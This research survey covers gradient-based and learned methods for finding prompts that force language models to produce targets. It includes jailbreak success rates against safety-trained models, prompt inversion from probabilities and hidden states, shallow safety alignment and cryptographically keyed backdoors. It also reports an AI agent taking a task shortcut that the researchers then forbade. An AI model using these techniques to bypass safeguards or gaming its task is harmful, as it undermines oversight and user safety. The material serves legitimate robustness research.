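*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) presents a software library of more than 15 search algorithms. The paper distinguishes gradient-based methods from continuous relaxations, such as PEZ, and zeroth-order methods, which use only the loss. It traces the gradient-based methods back to HotFlip.

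Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, looked for small spelling changes that would make a classifier put a news story in the wrong category. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to P made the classifier label a world news story as science and technology. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character changes, and HotFlip estimates the effects of all of them from one forward and one backward pass. It finds combinations of changes with a beam search, which follows several promising sequences at once and ranks them by their estimated effects.

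*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor from 2019, Universal Adversarial Triggers. This method looks for a short token sequence that works in front of many different inputs, so it averages the gradient over a batch of examples. It estimates the effect of each token swap with the formula (w_b − w_a) · h.

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the gradient only to shortlist tokens for one position, then ran the model with each one. They wanted prompts that would make models do useful tasks without further training, such as telling whether a film review was positive. The best prompt for the model RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to the review. With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a prompt that the researchers wrote by hand.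 The search for good settings on this task took two days on eight graphics processors.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in which positions it tests for token swaps. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, so the step achieves little if that position already has a good token. GCG spreads its 512 tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor but found that GCG did much better with the same number of tests.

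### Counting the cost

A standard GCG run tests 512 prompts in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. That is 40% of the 640,000 prompts that differ from the starting prompt by one token. Testing every one-token change at every step would take 320 million forward passes, or 1,250 times as many. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) also used 256,000 tests, with 256 in each of 1,000 steps.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) used a search without gradients. It went through the prompt once from left to right, tried every token in the vocabulary at each position and kept the best one, never returning to an earlier choice. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes 640,000 tests.

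For the teapot sentence, each test processes 20 prompt tokens and seven target tokens. At two operations per weight and token, each test takes 3.8 × 10¹¹ operations on a model with 7 billion weights, and all 256,000 tests take 9.7 × 10¹⁶. Computing the gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so doing this 500 times adds 0.6% to the total.

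The running time depends on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. An A100, a common data-center processor, can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the usual precision. The run takes 13 minutes if the software sustains 40% of that speed, and about 52 minutes if it sustains only 10%. The newer H100 is about three times as fast and would need about four minutes at 40%.

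### Cheaper steps

Testing candidates takes up nearly all of the computation, so *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) uses a smaller model to help screen them, leaving fewer for the large model to test.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the backward pass with a linear map trained to predict the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass. The predicted gradient affects only which candidates are shortlisted, because their version of GCG still chooses among them by exact loss. This version processed 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second as ordinary GCG and succeeded about as often.

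The backward pass, however, accounts for less than 1% of the operations in a standard GCG step. A speedup this large is therefore possible only where the backward pass takes much more of the running time, for instance because each step tests few candidates. The linear map also needs training for each model, objective and type of prompt. In one experiment with soft prompts, training took 159 to 260 seconds, and the method saved time overall only after at least 1,280 inputs.

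### Forcing random tokens

*Claudini* (2026) compares 33 earlier search methods on targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, which leaves no meaning to exploit. Each method controls a 15-token prompt with no other text around it. Every target could have a prompt that elicits it, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 3 × 10²² times as many possible prompts as possible targets.

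Each search has a budget of 10¹⁷ operations. A forward pass over 25 tokens takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations in a model with 7 billion weights, so the budget allows about 286,000 forward passes. Each step of GCG with 512 candidates uses the equivalent of 515 forward passes, including the gradient, so the search can run for about 555 steps. At 40% of peak speed, it takes about 13 minutes on an A100 or four on an H100. The same budget allows about a million forward passes on a model with 2 billion weights, so the results for small and large models are not directly comparable.

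The losses below are for targets that nobody used in developing or tuning the methods.

| Search method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed search (claude_v82) | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, a GCG variant, with tuned settings | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| I-GCG-LSGM, the best method with its original settings | 4.05 | 3.41 | 3.23 |
| GCG with tuned settings | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
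| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 9.24 |
| LLS, a genetic algorithm without gradients | 10.76 | 8.66 | 10.51 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 11.21 |

These figures appear to be averages per target token. *Claudini* defines the loss as a sum, but its algorithms take the average, and only an average fits the numbers. A uniform guess among Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole target. PEZ therefore did slightly worse on Llama-2 than a uniform guess. GCG's loss of 4.15 corresponds to a typical probability of 1.6% for each target token, too low for the model to produce the target reliably.

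AutoPrompt's loss was higher than GCG's on all five models, which supports the choice to test swaps at every position. LLS was the best of the four methods that *Claudini* classes as gradient-free, but its average loss was more than twice GCG's. The ranking applies only to this task. To compare the methods on equal terms, *Claudini* removed features that some methods had for other purposes.

### Searches designed by AI agents

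Claude Opus 4.6, working as an AI agent, designed the search at the top of the table. The researchers gave it the code and results of the earlier methods and asked it to design a better one. In each round, the agent used the results so far to write a new search algorithm, then tested it on five random targets. It ran 100 experiments, switching from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B when progress slowed.

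For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard tool for tuning settings automatically, to run 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. The best tuned method reached a loss of 1.41 on the five Qwen targets. The agent reached a lower loss by its sixth experiment and eventually got to 0.12.

Its best designs mostly combine two known ideas. The first, from ADC, is to give each position a weighted mixture of tokens, adjust the weights by gradient descent and gradually force each mixture toward a single token. The second, LSGM, is to reduce the part of the gradient that passes through the normalization layers, so the part that passes through the residual connections counts for more. A closely related design runs six such searches in parallel. Each update takes only a few forward passes' worth of computation per search, so the budget allows more than 10,000 updates, compared with about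 555 steps for GCG.

The improvement varied by model. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a loss of 0.27 corresponds to a typical probability of 76% per target token, compared with about 0.05% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B, the same design did slightly worse than GCG with its original settings, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. But the design beat the tuned version of I-GCG on two models the agent had not worked with, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

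Other agents had mixed results on new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the best method tuned with Optuna reached a loss of 2.24. Kimi K2.6 reached 0.24 with almost the same combination of ideas, GPT-5.5 reached 2.10, and GLM-5.1 reached 3.64.

The agents relied heavily on earlier research. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the five development targets was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. *Claudini* reports that most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. The few new ideas were mainly ways to lower the loss again after it had stopped falling, such as changing some tokens at random.

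GPT-5.5 also found a much simpler solution within eight attempts. Because the prompt is longer than the target, the search can start from a prompt that already contains the target, much like an instruction to repeat it. No other agent found this shortcut, which averaged a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any agent achieved without it. The researchers wanted better search algorithms, so they told GPT-5.5 not to use the shortcut and left it out of the main comparison. On the same model, GCG used its whole budget and ended with a loss of 7.62, although prompts that worked almost perfectly were easy to write by hand.

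## What does cheap success say about typical difficulty?

GCG often fails to make a model output a string of random tokens, but testers seldom want one. When the target is an ordinary word, sentence or reply, searches have often succeeded within minutes. Each success proves that a prompt exists for that target and that someone can find it. It is less clear what these successes imply about untried targets.

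### Forcing one token

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. They looked for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the model continue the passage with that target. For prompts of up to three tokens, they worked backwards from the passage, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. For longer prompts, they used GCG, with about 26,000 tests at each length.

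When the target was the article's actual next token, the search found a prompt in 97.0% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the model. For the 75 tokens the model rated most likely, the success rate was 85% to 89%. That rate is an average over all 75, so some may have been much harder to reach. For targets drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, a condition tested only on Falcon-7b, the search succeeded in 46% of 616 cases.

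Prompts of four tokens or fewer could make some of the least likely next tokens the most likely, and a token's initial rank had little to do with how long a prompt it needed. The search could include the target itself in the prompt, which may explain some of these successes. The failures don't prove that a token is unreachable, because GCG ran only about a tenth as many tests at each prompt length as in a standard run.

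### How the cost depends on the model, the target and the training

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that GCG made Vicuna-7B output an exact target string in 88% of cases and attempt a harmful task in 99%. The figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat were 57% and 56%.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation such a search needs by counting the operations it took to get harmful replies to half of a set of 200 requests. With GCG, the number rose from 20 trillion on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 400 trillion on one with 7 billion. Each test takes about 15 times as many operations on the larger model, so the number of steps rose by much less than the 20-fold increase in operations. Even 400 trillion operations is under 1% of a standard GCG run on a model of that size. The researchers allowed at most ten steps of 128 tests each, so their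 success rates are not comparable with those from 2023.

The search effort required also varied with the target. In one model, it differed about fivefold between categories of harmful request when the searcher used ready-made rewordings instead of gradients.

Safety training did not always make the search harder. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion weights. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on every request to the base model and on 31% after the first stage of further training, in which the model imitates example replies. After two more stages, GCG's success rate rose to 54%. Extra safety training of Qwen3-4B cut the success rate from 98% to 75% for a method that rewrites requests in plain language, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. They point out that this training used natural-language prompts, whereas GCG finds strings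 unlike any of them. That could explain why the training didn't protect against GCG, but not why GCG succeeded more often afterward.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mostly studied harmless tasks, such as getting a spam filter to misjudge an email. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest, but on spam it rose as model size increased 50-fold. More search computation steadily raised the success rate in nearly every setting.

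Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. But the models had trained against strings at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues put the string at the beginning instead, no model size reliably resisted the attack, so the training had made successful strings hard to find in one position but not in the other.

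Results like these have three common explanations. Most behaviors may be easy to elicit, the targets may have had very many solutions, or safety training may have changed only the first few tokens of a reply. More than one of these can be true.

### Are most behaviors easy to elicit?

The success rates above don't support this as a general claim, because they fall quickly as targets become less natural. Bhargava and colleagues' success rate for uniformly drawn next tokens was half their rate for true ones. The contrast is sharper for longer outputs. GCG forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce 57% of Zou and colleagues' target strings, which averaged 16 tokens. In *Claudini*, it usually did not come close to forcing Llama-2-7B to produce random targets of only ten tokens. Once a model has begun an ordinary sentence, it already assigns high probability to much of the rest, so the prompt doesn't have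 to change its predictions as much.

*Claudini* shows that difficulty also varies between models of about the same size, and that one method may succeed on a model where another fails. A success rate therefore doesn't measure a fixed property of the model.

"Most behaviors" has no meaning until someone says how to draw a behavior at random. A success rate applies to the kind of target the testers sampled. A tester who worries about an odd, specific behavior can't assume it resembles the targets in a benchmark.

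### Do the easy targets have very many solutions?

A counting argument gives this reading some support. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces only one of the |V|ⁿ possible n-token outputs, where |V| is the vocabulary size. The fraction of prompts that elicit a given output therefore averages 1/|V|ⁿ, for any model and any prompt length. Bhargava and colleagues give Falcon's vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, so an average of about 2 × 10⁴³ ten-token prompts produce each one-token target. For ten-token targets and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the average fraction is only about 10⁻⁴⁵.

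Individual targets can be far from the average. Models tend to write fluent text, so a fluent target should have many more solutions than a random string of the same length. A behavior that many different replies would satisfy has even more, because a prompt that produces any of those replies counts as a solution.

There are 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, where a suffix is a string that the tester adds to the end of a request. If one in 10⁴⁰ of them works, which is roughly the average for a nine-token target, then 10⁹⁰ / 10⁴⁰ = 10⁵⁰ suffixes work. Even with that many working suffixes, a tester sampling at random would need 10⁴⁰ tries on average to find one, or about 3 × 10²³ years at a billion tries per second.

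The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ is only an illustration. Random sampling cannot measure a fraction that small, because a million samples will usually contain no successes if the fraction is much below one in a million.

One of Zou and colleagues' results suggests that a search can fail even when a solution exists. When they ran a separate search for each harmful request to Llama-2-7B-Chat, they succeeded on 56%. When they instead optimized a single suffix on 25 requests together, it worked on 84% of 100 other requests. The two experiments did not use exactly the same requests, but both drew them from the same collection. Many of the individual searches therefore probably failed even though a working suffix existed.

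But a search can be hard even when many solutions exist. GCG usually failed on the random targets in *Claudini*, although each target has, on average, a vast number of prompts that produce it. The symmetric binary perceptron can also have exponentially many solutions in cases where every known algorithm fails to find one.

### When the loss leads to a solution

A guided search can quickly find one of the 10⁵⁰ working suffixes if the loss falls as the search gets closer to one. Suppose a suffix works when each of its 20 positions holds one of 320 suitable tokens, and the suitable tokens differ from position to position. One token in 100 is suitable at each position, so the fraction of suffixes that work is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, as before.

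If the loss falls each time a position gets a suitable token, the searcher can settle the positions one at a time. Each takes about 100 random tries, so the whole search takes about 2,000. If the loss falls only when two particular positions are both right, each pair takes about 10,000 tries, and the ten pairs take 100,000. The number of solutions stays the same throughout, but the cost depends on how many positions have to be right before the loss changes:

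| Positions that must be right together | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 500 million |
| 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ |

A standard GCG run makes 256,000 tests, which would be enough to cover groups of two tokens but not groups of four. GCG's gradient can improve on random tries within a group only if it favors suitable tokens before the whole group is right.

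Finding a prompt with little compute therefore usually requires that many solutions exist and that the loss falls along a path to at least one of them. In extreme cases one condition is enough. If half of all prompts work, a search can quickly find one without using the loss. If only one prompt works but every correct token lowers the loss, trying every token at each position in turn will find it. Real searches lie between these extremes. The loss is an unreliable guide, and having many solutions makes it more likely that a path of falling loss leads to one of them.

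Neither condition holds for a keyed trigger. Suppose a model shows a behavior only if a standard one-way function turns the prompt into one particular string of 256 bits. Whoever planted the trigger chose a prompt, computed its 256 bits and stored them in the model. About one prompt in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁷⁷, triggers the behavior. About 10¹³ of 10⁹⁰ prompts would therefore work, but they are too rare for random sampling to find.

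The loss doesn't help either, because changing a single token unpredictably changes about half of the 256 bits. A prompt with 19 of the 20 right tokens therefore looks no better than a random one. A searcher with white-box access could count how many bits match, but the next change to the prompt would scramble them again. The search can still succeed if a different prompt produces the same behavior without passing the check, and planted triggers can have such unintended alternatives.

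### Does safety training change only the first few tokens?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 69% of 330 requests, but to only 2% when they made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could succeed on ordinary tests just by changing how replies begin. They found that safety training mostly did this. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

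The way models learn helps explain this. Training on example refusals pushes up the score of each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At p = 0.1 the push is 0.9, but at p = 0.99 it is only 0.01. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that if a base model is nearly certain how a refusal continues, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to training. But the probabilities they measured in two Llama models leveled off at around one half, so the later tokens should still have some effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to a training signal that is concentrated on early tokens and decays later in the reply.

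A search against such a model only has to change the first few tokens of the reply, and the model continues from there. If that is why searches succeed, safety training that also covers later tokens should make them fail more often. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 19% on one benchmark and from 37% to 18% on another. Some of that drop may come from the additional safety training itself, which the original model had not received.

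Shallow training can't be the whole explanation, because GCG still succeeded in nearly a fifth of cases. Searches also work when there is no refusal to overcome. Howe and colleagues' classifiers had no safety training, and Bhargava and colleagues were forcing models to output ordinary words from Wikipedia.

The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and warns against generalizing from it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) presents a training method in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to answer. The changes this training produces are spread over the assessment and peak near the decision, so training can avoid concentrating them in the first few tokens.

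### Strings, capabilities and dispositions

Forcing a model to write a string shows little more than that some prompt produces it. If a model prints "The teapot is on the roof" because the prompt told it to repeat the sentence, this shows only that the model can copy.

A model shows a capability, such as solving a type of equation, only if it supplies the answer itself. A 20-token prompt carries about 300 bits, enough to spell out a short answer. If a tester searches for a prompt that forces the correct solution to one equation, the prompt they find may encode that solution. The tester can check for this by keeping the prompt unchanged and trying it on new questions. A 300-bit prompt cannot store the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a high score on those would have to come from the model. AutoPrompt's prompt for rating film reviews passed a test of this kind.

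Zou and colleagues counted a harmful reply as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the task. Their success rates for these tasks therefore measure how often the model complies, not whether it can do the task well. Howe and colleagues counted only cases that the model had handled correctly before the search began, so that its ordinary mistakes would not count as successes of the search.

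A single rude restaurant review doesn't show whether a model has a persistently rude component. To find out, a tester would have to let the model keep writing, preferably on unrelated subjects, and see whether the rudeness continues. Bhargava et al. checked one token per prompt, and Zou et al. and Ehghaghi et al. judged single replies, so their success rates don't measure how hard it is to bring out a lasting disposition.

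## Can a trained model find eliciting prompts faster than a fresh search?

GCG starts its search from scratch for every new target. In amortized search, developers instead train a model once to propose prompts, and then need only a few proposals and tests for each new target. Researchers have trained such models for two tasks, language model inversion and elicitation. Inversion means recovering the prompt that someone used, so there is one right answer. In elicitation, any prompt that produces the wanted behavior will do, but perhaps nobody has written one.

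### When training pays off

Suppose training costs C, a fresh search costs s per target, and generating and testing proposals costs c per target. For n targets, fresh searches cost n·s in total and the trained model costs C + n·c. The totals are equal when

n = C/(s − c).

If c is at least as large as s, training never pays off.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on a million pairs of prompts and responses. The model then proposed 25 prompts for each new target text. The prompts in the training pairs had 64 tokens. If the responses did too, generating the pairs and training on them once took about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, at two operations per weight for each token read and six for each token in training. Proposing and testing 25 prompts takes about 10¹⁴ operations. A standard GCG run on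 texts of this length takes about 5 × 10¹⁷, so the trained model requires less total computation than GCG after about 16 targets. Several further rounds of training may have doubled the number of targets needed.

The result is very different if fresh searches take little compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed only about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations to succeed on half of their requests to a model of similar size. At that rate, the same training would save compute only after about 27,000 targets.

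The formula also assumes that both methods succeed equally often. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the queries each method made to the target model. They trained one proposer on 140,000 conversations and used it for every task. They also trained a separate proposer for each task by reinforcement learning, which took a few thousand queries each time. At 3,000 queries per task, the shared proposer would use fewer queries in total from about 47 tasks onward. Huang and colleagues suggest that sharing may be worthwhile above 100 tasks.

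But the shared proposer succeeded much less often than the specialized ones. When the task was to make a model contradict its own correct answer after a user wrongly objected, the shared proposer succeeded in 10% of cases and the specialized ones in 45%, averaged over five target models. When the task was to make a model overlook a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a diet, the specialized proposers succeeded in 19% of cases and the shared one never did.

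### Recovering a prompt from probabilities

A model's next-token probabilities contain information about the whole prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the model's predictions before and after. The swap still changed the exact probabilities many tokens later, mainly those of unlikely tokens.

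They then trained an inverter, a model that reads the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens and writes out a prompt. Their dataset contained 2.33 million prompts. On held-out prompts from this dataset, the inverter recovered 27% exactly for Llama-2 7B and 23% for its chat version. On a collection of programming requests and another of conversations with an assistant, it recovered only 6% to 11%. The best of 20 handwritten requests to reveal the prompt did better than the inverter on the base model, recovering 37% exactly, but none of the 20 recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

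Many services don't show every token's probability, but some let users add a bonus to any token's score. The smallest bonus that makes a token the top choice equals the gap between its score and the top score. Morris and colleagues find this bonus by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. Doing this for every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary, at 16 bits of precision, takes about 512,000 queries.

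Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, found that most of these numbers are redundant. All the token scores come from one hidden vector h with D entries, so for any two tokens with weight vectors w_i and w_j,

log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h.

Each such difference is one linear equation for h, so D independent differences contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of probabilities needed from 100,277 to roughly 4,600.

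The savings let the inverter use the probabilities at many steps of the reply instead of one. Replies often echo or paraphrase the prompt, so later steps can reveal words that the first step leaves unclear. For Llama 2 Chat, the inverter recovered 24% of prompts exactly from one step and 51% from 64 steps. For Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33% from 32 steps.

The inverter did much worse on models it had not trained on. Its token overlap with the true prompts fell from 84% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 47% on the 13B version and 38% on Mistral 7B. An inverter that used only text reached 61% on Mistral. Nazir and colleagues suspect that their inverter relies on quirks of the model it trained on. Training took about a week on four graphics processors, or roughly 670 processor-hours, so retraining for each new model takes substantial compute.

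### Recovering a prompt from text alone

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter that needs only the reply. They had the target model write one text starting with each token in its vocabulary, reversed each text token by token, and trained a small model to continue the results. After further training on 400 real prompts, the inverter reads a reply backward and continues into a prompt that might have come before it.

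They also ran the recovered prompts through the target model to see whether it would produce the original replies again, which is what matters for elicitation. On 100 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, the new replies had an overlap score of 65 out of 100 with the originals. When the inverter's further training used a different collection of prompts, the score was 13.

Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" score of 65 for the prompts. This can't be the percentage of prompts recovered in full. A fully recovered prompt has a token overlap of 100, so if 65% were fully recovered, the average overlap would be at least 65. They report an average of 64.

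### Reading a prompt from hidden states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state, even after any fixed number of training steps. In its experiments on several models, none of about 5 billion pairs of prompts had the same final state.

The paper also gives an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt without training. SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position of the prompt. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| tries, where |V| is the vocabulary size, and SipIt uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

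SipIt recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took 65 minutes. PEZ, which searches for an approximate match, recovered none. SipIt also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but computing the prompt from it is difficult, and the paper leaves open how to do so efficiently. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) trains an inverter to recover only the prompt's meaning, using 2.68 million pairs of prompts and single hidden states from Llama 3.2 1B.

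None of this solves elicitation, because a hidden state exists only after someone has run the prompt. If a tester had recorded the hidden states of a model reading the factors of RSA-2048, SipIt could recover the factors one token at a time, but without that recording the tester has no states to match prompts against. Inventing a target state doesn't help, because an arbitrary vector almost never equals a state that some prompt produces.

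Recorded states also make the search easy because a tester can use them to confirm each token separately. When the tester has only the desired output, a correct first token may have no visible effect until many others are correct too.

Injectivity is compatible with many prompts producing the same output. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the proof extends from hidden states to the full list of next-token probabilities, assuming exact arithmetic. But greedy decoding keeps only the top token from that list, so vast numbers of prompts share each short output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the related point that an input built to match a model's outputs may look nothing like the original. This is a failure for inversion, which tries to recover the original input, but not for elicitation, which only needs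 an input that produces the output.

### Training a model to propose prompts

Li and colleagues train models, which they call investigators, to propose prompts. Running a model on a prompt is easier than finding a prompt that produces a given output, so they built their training data by running Llama-3.1 8B on a million passages of web text and recording its continuations. They then trained the investigator to predict each passage from its continuation.

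This teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right subject, but not necessarily ones that work. In the next stage, the investigator proposes five prompts for each target text, and training shifts it toward those that make the target model more likely to produce the text.

The investigator soon converged on asking the model to repeat the target, a shortcut that an AI agent also found while designing search algorithms. To get more varied prompts, Li and colleagues added training rounds that penalized prompts the earlier versions would have proposed. Later versions produced prompts that began with, for example, a table of relevant facts or a passage that leads naturally into the target.

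They tested the investigators on 4,096 new continuations of web text. The score was the log-probability of the target given the best proposed prompt, apparently averaged over tokens. The score rose from −0.84 after the first stage to −0.62 after the second and −0.53 with all the versions combined. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 43%, 54% and 59%. Even 59% doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will reproduce the whole text.

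The investigators can also look for a prompt whose response matches a description instead of an exact text. One model writes a response that fits the description, and a second looks for a prompt that leads to that response. Li and colleagues used this method to make Llama-3.1 8B state common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. With 25 tries at each of 3,600 descriptions, the method succeeded on 85% of them. It succeeded on 82% after only the first stage of training.

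Some of these successes show little about what the model believes. In one, the target claim was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued it. The grader, which was the same model that wrote the reply, only had to judge whether the reply supported the claim.

Prompts from investigator models trained against Llama-3.1 8B often worked on related models but much less often on others. For a set of harmful sentences, these prompts elicited the exact text in 99% of cases on Llama-3.1 8B and 76% on Llama-3.3 70B, but in about 10% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

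Two generator models from 2024 learned from suffixes found by search instead of ordinary prompts. AmpleGCG trained on successful suffixes from GCG runs. AdvPrompter alternated between searching for suffixes that lower the target model's loss and training on the ones it found.

### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses a model that someone else has trained. Most language models write from left to right, so they can't easily work from a response back to its prompt. A diffusion language model fills in a sequence of blanks over many steps, in any order, so the tester can fix the response and let the model fill in the prompt.

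The tester pays nothing for training, so C is zero and the method saves money from the first target if c is below s. The proposals don't depend on the target model, so the tester can reuse them on other models.

If each proposal works with probability α, the chance that at least one of N works is

1 − (1 − α)^N.

With α = 0.1%, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 proposals succeeds, but with α = 10⁻⁴⁰ all of them almost certainly fail. The paper argues that α should be large enough when the diffusion model and the target learned from similar text, because both will then match prompts with responses in largely the same way. In support of this, diffusion models trained on more text did better against the hardest targets. Versions trained further to answer questions did poorly, apparently because that training weakened their ability to work backward from a response to a prompt.

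The experiments used 100 harmful requests, with 2,000 proposals for each. The method succeeded on every request to three ordinary chat models and on 88% to 100% of requests to three models with extra training against attacks. GCG succeeded on 70% to 97% of requests to the ordinary models and at most 20% to the models with extra training. With 100 proposals per request, the method succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 4% for GCG prompts found on a Llama model.

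With so many tries, the result is sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, 86% of requests would have at least one false success among 2,000 replies. The method kept its advantage with a different grader. In later work that the paper cites, training models on prompts from a diffusion model made the method much less successful.

### What training cannot supply

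A proposer learns from pairs of prompts and responses, so it depends on behavior the target model has already shown. If one prompt in a billion brings out a behavior, a million training prompts have only a 0.1% chance of including an example. A proposer may still generalize from similar behaviors, but nothing in its training shows whether it has generalized correctly.

Reinforcement learning can go beyond the original prompts because the proposer learns from its own attempts, but those attempts must differ in quality. Huang and colleagues compare each attempt's score with the average of its group. If every attempt fails and gets the same score, the differences are all zero and the proposer learns nothing about the task from that group.

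Hints can help produce the first successes. In one experiment with Mistral 7B, Huang and colleagues trained a proposer to make the model contradict its own correct answer. The proposer succeeded in less than 10% of cases when its instructions didn't mention the goal and about 40% when they did. When it also had to write a strategy before each message, it succeeded in almost 80%.

Success can also narrow the search, because the proposers tended to settle on one kind of message, such as insisting that the model had just said something wrong. Training on a single question was enough to reach an average success rate of about 30% across all 73 questions. Relying on one kind of message is an efficient way to show that a weakness exists, but it leaves other ways of eliciting the same behavior untested. The shared proposer's messages were more varied.

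One-way functions set a stricter limit. Anyone can multiply pairs of random primes to produce unlimited training examples, then train a model to predict the primes from the product. If this worked on new products of any length after a polynomial amount of training, the whole procedure, from generating the examples to running the model, would be a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

The same argument applies to any one-way function, because training time counts toward the polynomial limit in the definition. Cryptographers also use a stronger definition that rules out every inverter of polynomial size, no matter how long it took to train. An inverter may still memorize some examples, but these make up a negligible share of the possible outputs.

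Training can still make inversion faster without making it efficient in this sense. For a function that behaves randomly on N inputs, a known method builds a table in about N steps, then inverts most outputs in about N^(2/3) steps each, using a similar amount of memory. With N = 2⁶⁰, a fresh search takes about 2⁶⁰ steps and a search with the table takes about 2⁴⁰, so building the table saves steps overall after only a few searches. With N = 2²⁵⁶, nobody could finish building the table, and even with it each search would take about 2¹⁷¹ steps.

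## Can someone plant a trigger that only a key holder can find?

A one-way function can keep a planted trigger secret, because the model stores only the function's output. But anyone who sees the trigger once can reuse it, like a password. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) avoid this weakness in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* by using digital signatures, which give every input its own trigger.

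### How digital signatures work

In a signature scheme, the signer uses a secret key to compute a signature σ for a message m. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that σ is valid for m.

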